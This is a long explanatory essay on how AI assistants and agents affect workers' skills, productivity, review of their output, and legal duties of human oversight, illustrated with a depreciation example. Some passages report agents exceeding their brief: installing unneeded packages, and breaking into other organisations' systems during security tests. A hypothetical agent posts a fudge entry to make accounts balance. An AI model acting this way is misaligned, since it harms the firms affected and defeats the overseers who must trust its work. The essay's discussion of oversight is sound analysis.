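The trial lasted only about an hour and measured what people knew immediately afterwards, not a month later or after using Trio at work. Participants took the quiz without AI, so it doesn't measure how well they would have done with the assistant. Both researchers did the work at or through Anthropic, which sells AI assistants, so they had no obvious commercial reason to find that an assistant impairs learning.

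The week the paper appeared, the programmer Goedecke wrote in a blog post, *How does AI impact skill formation?*, that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The trial isn't evidence that AI makes people slower, since the assistant's users finished slightly sooner. No one in the trial lost a skill they already had, either. At AccComp, accountants forgot a task or never learned it while software did it for them, and the trial is relevant only to the failure to learn.

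### Sixteen developers and a stopwatch

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing faults and adding features, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

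The table converts the average results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Time for the same task with AI allowed | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers beforehand | 76 |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | 80 |
| Measured in the trial | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The plausible range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, and even the lower end is far from what they believed. One likely reason for the mistake is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so developers could judge only by how the work felt.

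The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. They stressed that many of these were specific to the setting. Developers who know a project well, and whose colleagues will reject work below its standards, have less to gain from a tool that lacks context about the project. The trial also had few participants, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before.

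The finding about self-assessment has held up better than the slowdown. It is also a problem for research like Lee and colleagues' survey, which depends on people's impressions of their own effort. But people are sometimes right about the effects of AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers without an assistant correctly said they had learned more than those with one.

### METR's later results

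METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The following February, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results that point towards a speed-up. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. The range for the first group runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and for the second from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

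Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

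An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers have some idea which tasks AI will speed up most, even if they misjudge the total speed-up.

Self-reported gains are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even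 though the project didn't need one.

METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

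Other recent estimates suggest that the tools have changed greatly since the first trial. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding tools alone had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output, if each line was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi on AI systems that help to build their successors, reports that METR later investigated Anthropic directly. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research.

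Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools would therefore be a mistake. But producing code faster doesn't mean people have checked it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that higher coding productivity did not fully carry through to finished software, partly because reviews took longer.

### Experts, beginners and the years between

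Several of these studies suggest that people need to know a task to supervise an assistant that does it. Lee's participants were more likely to say they thought critically when they were confident in their own ability, and Choi and Xie's experienced accountants were better at deciding when to step in. Shen and Tamkin found that people who had an assistant while learning a task knew less about it afterwards.

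If all three findings hold more widely, a firm's next generation of accountants may be unable to check its software, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. This prediction is plausible, but it combines results from office workers, accountants and programmers, and no study has followed the same people from their first week with an assistant until they had to supervise one. An MIT Sloan article on Xie's work lists how to prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI among the questions for future research.

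Some workers describe the opposite experience. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly allowed them to do. While 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and many said they had learned new skills. This is a gain in control, since people who can attempt more kinds of work depend less on specialists. But people working outside their own field are also the least able to judge the output, and Choudhuri notes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work. The survey didn't test what the developers had learned, and their employer sells AI tools.

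Longer-term data offer some support for both views. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce a ban on AI, so users who solve problems with AI's help and users who have AI solve the problems for them can get equally good results. Yao matched the users to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The data were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practice.

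Yao's evidence covers years instead of an hour, and it fits the differences Shen and Tamkin saw between ways of using an assistant. But the users chose their own way of working, and more determined programmers may both practise more and use AI more sensibly. People who enter elite contests also have a strong incentive to stay able to work without AI, which an accountant with a monthly deadline may lack.

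*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can test what people learn, but only on a small scale. The companies that run AI tools have records of enormous numbers of users, but these records show what people do with the tool and their existing skills, not whether they are acquiring new ones. For example, a log might show that a bookkeeper accepted 98% of an assistant's suggestions, but not whether she understood them or could have categorised the invoices herself.

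Researchers have studied discretion even less than skill. The examples of Lee's sales representative and Choi and Xie's juniors suggest that targets and seniority affect how people use an assistant. But none of these studies used questions like those in the British survey of task discretion to compare the same workers before and after an assistant arrived. An accountant who saves three hours a week on data entry might choose how to spend them, or her manager might give her more clients. Either could explain the 55% increase in client support.

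The studies also don't show how well people could take over after years with an assistant. Finding out requires some people to work without one, which is becoming harder to arrange. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the second pilot, despite stricter warnings, and the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Some developers declined to join METR's study or withheld tasks from it. At AccComp, the accountants' difficulties were discovered only because managers replaced the software for an unrelated reason.

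## AI agents that carry out whole jobs

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a stated goal. A bookkeeper can write "Record the new machine and bring its depreciation up to date", and the agent can make the entries in the ledger while the bookkeeper is away. An AI assistant, by contrast, suggests an entry and waits for the bookkeeper to accept it.

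An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as one that opens a file and one that posts an entry. The model writes a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a request, which the harness treats as the final answer.

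Suppose the bookkeeper gives the instruction at the end of December. The agent might take these steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the supplier's invoice | €12,000, dated 1 April |
| 2 | Searches the asset register | No entry for this machine |
| 3 | Registers the machine in the class "Machinery" | A charge of €200 a month |
| 4 | Runs depreciation for April to December | Nine charges, €1,800 in total |
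| 5 | Draws up a trial balance | Both columns agree |

The accounting package does all the arithmetic, so the €1,800 is calculated as reliably as it was when the bookkeeper filled in the form. But the agent chose the class, which sets the machine's life, and decided which documents to read and when to stop. If it had picked "Computers" in step 3, the charge would have been wrong even though the columns still agreed.

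### Where a person can step in

The bookkeeper gives up control over the steps but has several chances to keep control over the result. The easiest is when writing the brief, where adding "as machinery, over sixty months" takes a few seconds and settles the most important choice.

Permissions limit what the agent can do, however it interprets the brief. The firm could let it read any invoice but require a person's approval before it posts anything. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with several such limits, built by the data company Mercor with Ramp, which sells finance software. The harness gives each agent only the tools it needs, checks every request before running it, and blocks exact repeats of earlier requests. Several agents can read files at once, but the harness makes changes one at a time so that they don't conflict.

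The bookkeeper can also interrupt the agent halfway, but only if she is watching, and Bainbridge's work on plant operators suggests that people are bad at watching for long. Tests can run without anyone watching. For example, a short program could compare the cost of equipment in the ledger with the total in the asset register, and halt the job if they differ. Finally, someone can review the finished entries.

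When a person has to approve every action an agent takes, much of the effort goes into harmless requests. In one run that Benchek and colleagues describe, an agent called tools 41 times to reconcile a single account. Many of those calls were requests to open or search a file. At ten seconds each, a person would need about seven minutes to approve all 41.

### Vibe coding and what professionals do

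Programmers disagree about how closely to supervise agents. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called one extreme "vibe coding". The programmer tells the agent what to build, accepts its changes without reading them, runs the program, and describes anything that looks wrong. The programmer still sets the goal, but can correct only faults that appear when the program runs.

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks of their own choosing, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years' professional experience. Nine of the 13 carefully read every change the agent made, and all nine were working in a field they knew. The developers handed over work in small pieces. Two had plans of about seventy steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at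 a time, and a typical prompt covered about two steps. Survey respondents said they had to change the agent's code about half the time.

The title overstates the result a little. Three developers, all working outside their own field, told the agent what they needed, let it write the code, and didn't necessarily read it. They still took care by watching what the program did, and two of them rejected extra software the agent tried to install. But some of the people least able to judge the code read it least. The thirteenth developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the existing program.

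In the survey, 33 developers considered agents suitable for simple tasks and one didn't. For complex tasks, three did and 16 didn't. Respondents favoured agents for following a well-defined plan (28 to 2), but not for business rules and other work that needs specialised knowledge (2 to 15). Depreciating a machine is a simple task that depends on business rules, so it is hard to say whether these developers would have considered agents suitable for it.

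Huang and colleagues recruited the survey's respondents through AI-related software projects, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented. People may also read code more carefully when a researcher is watching. The study dates from August to October 2025, and agents have improved since.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off this approval requirement completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The longest 0.1% of stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

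Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new ones. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is closer to how a manager supervises a colleague. Claude Code paused to ask a question about twice as often as people interrupted it.

These figures measure how often people stepped in, but not whether they did so at the right moments. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste as they learn the product. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of requests. That rate would be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless, but it could be just as high if people had stopped reading them.

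### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some jobs are too large for anyone to review by reading. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how agents had translated Bun, a program he co-founded that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, whose models did the translating.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel in four groups of sixteen, rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took roughly twelve more hours. One engineer supervised the whole job, which took eleven days.

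At 400 lines an hour, four times the speed Panko recommends for careful inspection, a person would need about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 working weeks, to read the original code alone. The Rust version added over a million lines. To read those in eleven days, Sumner would have had to read slightly more than one line a second without sleeping.

In an account quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Sumner says he spent most of the eleven days monitoring the agents and reading samples of their output for bugs. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the loop that was producing the code. To decide whether he could responsibly merge the result, he relied on a test suite that makes about a million checks and works whatever language the program is written in. Claude also reviewed each change twice, with instructions to look for faults. Willison later found the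 Rust version inside Claude Code, which apparently runs it on millions of devices.

Most of this account comes from Sumner and Anthropic, which published it as a guide for customers with similar jobs. It is more convincing because the company put the new version into its own product. But a translation is unusually easy to check. The agents could compare their results with those of the old program, which served as an independent check like the separately calculated number that Babbage wanted at the foot of each page. An agent that writes a new program or closes this month's accounts has no earlier version to compare with.

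### What happens when output doubles

A firm without such tests depends more on people to review the work. A simple formula gives the number of errors they miss:

errors passed = items × error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

Suppose a firm processes 1,000 invoices a month and 2% of the entries are wrong, which makes 20 errors. A reviewer checks 90% of the entries and notices 60% of the errors in them, the average detection rate that Panko found for spreadsheets. The reviewer catches 20 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 10.8 errors in an average month, and 9.2 get through. The firm then brings in an agent and doubles its output, but the reviewer's hours stay the same.

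| Situation | Entries | Errors made | Share checked | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Twice the output | 2,000 | 40 | 45% | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Twice the output, half the error rate | 2,000 | 20 | 45% | 5.4 | 14.6 |

The reviewer can still check only 900 entries, so all 20 additional errors get through, and the total number of missed errors more than triples. The reviewer could check 90% of the entries for half as long each, but if that halves the detection rate, the total stays the same. To bring the total back to 9.2, the agent's error rate would have to be about 0.6%, less than a third of the rate when people did the work.

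The firm could also have a second AI system review everything. That system would need to catch about two-thirds of the remaining 29.2 errors. It might manage this, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it is likely to miss some of the same errors.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company in roughly this position, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the shared code.

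The company reached the target after ten months. On average, each developer made 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, compared with 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work. More people were also writing code, so the total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

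| Share of pull requests | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So the amount of careful review stayed roughly constant as output grew, as in the invoice example.

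Assuming that developers' error rate didn't change, reviewers noticed 60% of errors, and AI review caught none, the formula predicts that about 27% more errors per pull request would get past review, and nearly four times as many in total. If only reviews with comments catch errors, the increase per pull request is about 14%.

The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly, although either increase should have raised it. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the table shows that the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

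These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer looked for, or the agents may have made fewer mistakes than the developers. But developers revert a change only when someone notices a fault in it, and a team that reads less of the code will notice fewer faults. He and colleagues say that reverts and merges do not capture defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. Conditions at the company were also close to ideal, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. In its older code, the gain in output was small and could have been due to chance.

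*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code that 224 organisations keep on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Only about 50% of their work was reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the difference.

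*On Autopilot* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Closing the books month after month

A programmer can revert a bad change, but an accounting error that nobody notices carries over into the next month's opening balances. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested the effects of such errors with AccountingBench, a benchmark that used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Language models had to close the company's books each month, completing and checking that month's entries before starting the next. The researchers compared the results with those of a qualified accountant.

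yunyu, in *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, a post announcing the test, reports that Claude 4 and Grok 4 were within 1% of the accountant's figures after the first month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the researchers on what followed. All the models accumulated errors, and overall balances ended up more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars.

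The later months must have gone much worse than the first to produce this result. If each month's entries were 1% too high, the running total would also stay 1% too high. According to Public Accountant, the models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before working out what the source data meant, and then struggled to undo the mistake. Once errors had built up, the models stopped trying to correct them.

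The bookkeeping example shows one way an error can spread. In April the agent records the €12,000 machine as "Repairs". In May the firm buys a €3,000 attachment from the same supplier, also with a life of sixty months. The agent looks up how the firm treated the last invoice and records the attachment as "Repairs" too. By December the firm has charged €15,000 to the year's expenses instead of €2,200 (nine months of €200 and eight of €50). Checking whether the firm treats this supplier consistently would not reveal the error, because both invoices were recorded the same way.

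AccountingBench covers one company and models from mid-2025. In 2026, Benchek and colleagues tested nine newer models on 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and listed the requirements for each answer, about fourteen on average. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of these requirements.

Consistency was a bigger problem. Each model did every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, and none got more than 2.6% right all eight times. The second standard is strict, because an agent that succeeded 90% of the time would pass all eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), but repeated success matters for work such as closing a firm's books, which has to be done twelve times a year.

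The models generally did worst on schedules and accruals, the category that would include a depreciation schedule. Claude Fable 5 met 51% of the requirements there. These scores probably understate how well agents would do at everyday bookkeeping, because the designers deliberately chose companies whose tasks were hard for three earlier models. They also left out tasks that need a person's help, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent asks for help when it should. The test covers each company at only a single month-end, so it can't show whether the newer models still carry errors forward.

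One of the published examples involves a law firm that pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them. The agent had to reconcile a list of these costs with the general ledger. Both showed a balance of zero, and the agent correctly reported that they agreed. However, the firm had recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses when they belonged in the account for recoverable client costs. The agent had treated matching totals as proof that nothing was missing, which is also an easy mistake to make with a trial balance. It had never opened the document with instructions for recording the fees.

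Other tests have produced higher scores on easier or more varied work. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 models was 77.3% accurate across 101 accounting tasks. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, ran that test. In a newer round, described in its *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model missed about one task in six. The company concludes that models need a proper accounting system around them, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

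*FinBalance* (2026) offers some independent support for that view. The models tested had to turn a set of documents into journal entries and then into a balance sheet. The balance sheets they reported often didn't match their own entries. An agent working through an accounting package would avoid this mistake, because the package calculates the balance sheet from the entries, but the agent could still post the wrong entries.

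### Comprehension debt

Even if an agent made no mistakes, the firm's staff could end up knowing less about its records. Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean short cuts that make later changes harder. "Comprehension debt" is the growing gap between the software or records an organisation depends on and how much of them its people understand.

The figures from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how fast the gap can grow. Before the target, 11 in every 100 pull requests had no human reviewer. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human reviewer, nine times as many as before. Their authors may have read the code, but in most cases an agent had written it. One developer told Huang and colleagues that he disliked an agent "changing stuff without me actually understanding what's going on".

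In Naur's terms, a program that nobody has ever read would be dead from the start, however well it runs. The practical problem comes later, when the firm wants to change something, as happened at AccComp.

People who are less worried about this point out that programmers stopped reading compiler output decades ago, and few of them miss it. Tests can show whether a program works, and an AI reviewer can read every line without getting tired. If someone needs to know how the code works, an agent can explain it. Bun is a good example for their side. A controlled experiment also found no sign that code written with AI's help was harder for other developers to build on.

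The comparison with compilers overlooks that people who use a compiler can still read the source code. When an agent writes a program from a loose description, the program may be the only exact statement of what it does. Tests can provide another, but only for the cases they cover. A test can confirm that a €12,000 machine produces a charge of €200 a month, but whoever wrote the test had to know that the cost should be spread over sixty months. Explanations on demand help only the people who ask for them, and FAMSyst's users seldom did.

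Nobody needs to understand every line of code, and a firm can choose where its reviewers spend their time. Pricing rules deserve more of that time than the layout of a report. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

AI companies face the same problem in their own research, where agents now help to build later models. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outside group has published a comparable measurement, so the figure is best read as a rough sign that Claude's share is growing.

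### Actions nobody asked for

Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed said agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections of code or installing unnecessary packages. One was annoyed when an agent changed a file he was editing.

OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests in 2026. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations, but people share the blame for at least some of these cases, since Anthropic found that its tests had been set up wrongly.

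When earlier layers fail, they return a bad version of what the person wanted. A faulty compiler produces the wrong program, for example, and a chatbot may misread a request. An AI agent can also do something entirely different while carrying out a job, because it chooses its own steps and has tools that can affect things outside the task.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent finds that the equipment account and the asset register differ by €500. It might correct the register, or it might post €500 to "Repairs" to make the two agree, or change an entry from last year. If the bookkeeper then reviews only the depreciation she asked for, she will find nine correct charges of €200. To find the other change, she would need a log of everything the agent did. To prevent it, the firm would have to close last year's accounts to the agent and require approval for any entry outside the accounts named in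 the brief.

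## Laws and standards that require human control

Firms that limit what their agents can post, and log everything else, usually do so by choice, but lawmakers have begun to require human control over some automated systems. A firm can easily satisfy such a rule on paper by giving someone an "approve" button, so the rule's effect depends largely on what counts as control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further instructions from a person. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep meaningful control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what "meaningful" meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account that also covers civilian machines. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful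 control, because even a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that a system must meet. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would behave differently if they were different. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, which shows that a run of correct answers doesn't prove a system is tracking the right thing.

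The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander will make the moral decisions, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then no single person meets both requirements, and arguably nobody is morally responsible for the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

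The depreciation entry shows how these conditions apply to office work. At the end of June, after three monthly charges of €200 on the €12,000 machine, the owner decides that it will last four years instead of five. The remaining €11,400 should now be depreciated over 45 months, at €253.33 a month.

A bookkeeper who keeps the ledger by hand makes this change as soon as the owner mentions it, so the entry reflects the owner's reason. The entry can also be traced to someone who can explain the new figure and expects to answer for it.

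Accounting software keeps posting €200 until someone changes the setting, so it tracks the reasons of whoever set up the asset class, perhaps years ago. Tracing can also fail. At AccComp, the Finnish firm whose accountants forgot how to handle fixed assets, some accountants were legally responsible for records they no longer understood. The software's vendor understood the calculations but wasn't responsible for the clients' books. The same gap exists between programmer and commander, in a much more dangerous setting.

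An agent might track the owner's reasons better than the older software does, for example by reading an email about the machine's shorter life and updating the register without anyone filling in a form. But it might also have chosen the class "Machinery" only because the supplier's last invoice was for machinery, a cue unrelated to the owner's reasons. The bookkeeper could test this by giving it an invoice for a computer from the same supplier. For tracing, she would need to know that the agent chooses the class itself, know what it tends to get wrong, and accept responsibility for the entries.

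Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people who operate a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do their job properly, and that its designers must not make this check unduly difficult. The subpostmasters who used Horizon had no practical way to check this.

A firm can also improve control by changing the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Blocking an agent's access to last year's accounts works the same way.

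The definition leaves some hard questions open, including whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. A system can also meet the definition and still behave badly. For example, an owner who orders an agent to understate the firm's profit, and knows exactly how it will do so, has meaningful control even though the result is fraud.

### Formal and real authority

A supervisor can have the right to reject every entry and still decide very few of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project to a boss, who may overrule it. With probability E, the boss learns enough to judge the options and picks the one that is best for her. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because choosing a different project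 without that knowledge could be worse.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 entries a month. The supervisor studies a share E of them, decides those herself, and approves the rest unread. The last two columns show how many entries end up as she would have wanted, depending on how often the agent proposes what she would have chosen.

| Share studied (E) | Entries she decides | Entries she approves unread | As she would want, if 90% of proposals match | As she would want, if 60% match |
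|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 98 | 92 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 94 | 76 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 91 | 64 |

Her formal authority covers all 100 entries in every row, while her real authority falls from 80 entries to 10. If the agent usually proposes what she would have chosen, she loses little and may not notice the change.

In the model, the boss reads less when she has more subordinates, when a decision is urgent, or when she trusts the subordinate more. If getting an entry right is worth €50 to the firm and 90% of proposals match, studying one more is worth €5 on average (10% of €50). If 99% match, it is worth 50 cents, less than a minute of her time costs. So even a diligent supervisor can end up reading almost nothing as the agent improves.

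Aghion and Tirole designed their model for people, and it fits software poorly in several ways. Their subordinate knows the right project but recommends another because it suits him better, perhaps by helping his career. An accounting agent has no career and may have exactly the same goal as its supervisor. Unread approval would then be harmless in the model but not in an office, where an agent trying to find the right category can still misread the invoice. The table allows for this by treating a mistake like a difference of opinion, but the two have different remedies. A boss can bring a subordinate's interests closer to her own by paying him a share of the profit, but that wouldn't keep an agent from misreading an invoice.

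The model's subordinate also admits when he has learned nothing. In AccountingBench, the language models that closed a company's books sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant.

The model also implies that a boss should take on slightly too many subordinates, because they have more reason to look for good projects when she has little time to interfere. Software doesn't need this incentive, so a supervisor overloaded with an agent's proposals loses control without any benefit.

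### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
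- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

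The items about understanding are close to the tracing condition, and the power to override or stop a system is formal authority. Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum share of errors they must catch. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation using a high-risk system must also make sure its overseers are competent.

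In the workplace, the high-risk class covers systems that help recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. One example on the European Commission's *Employment* page is a law firm's program that scores associates on their billing hours and how quickly they answer emails, then uses the score to assign work. A parcel company's program that alerts an employee to misrouted parcels is outside the class, because it helps people do their jobs without evaluating them.

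By this reasoning, the employment rules would not cover an agent that records depreciation, unless it also ranked the bookkeepers by speed and gave the fastest ones the best clients. The rules therefore mainly protect workers whom a system judges, and do much less for workers who have to supervise a system that has taken over their tasks.

An employer can't necessarily escape the EU's rules on high-risk AI by having a manager sign each decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the test is whether the system materially influences the outcome, even if a manager formally decides. The Commission describes a ride-hailing platform where human oversight "exists formally", but the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the people overseeing that system have formal authority but little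 real authority.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, including those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, so nobody can yet say how well Article 14 works.

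The effect of these requirements will depend largely on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight is effective. With a checklist, an inspector might confirm that a recruitment system has a stop button and that its overseer attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector could plant fifty unjustified rejections among the system's real ones and count how many the overseer reversed.

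### Who answers for the accounts

Older rules on financial reporting apply to the depreciation entry, whoever or whatever makes it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Each year, management must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on these controls. Managers keep their responsibilities under the Act even when they use software or hire a vendor.

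Managers must not call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a significant error in the accounts, even if the accounts contain no error. Like the tracking condition, this rule concerns what would happen if something went wrong. At a large company, recording one €12,000 machine as "Repairs" would be too small an error to matter, but an agent that did the same with 300 machines bought on the same day would understate the year's profit by €3.06 million.

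In a 2013 alert, staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, warned auditors that a signature on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review worked. An auditor should find out what the reviewer looked at, how large a discrepancy had to be before they investigated it, and what they did next. A reviewer of an agent's depreciation entries could answer that she compares the register with the ledger and follows up any difference above €500, but it would not be adequate to say only that she approved them all.

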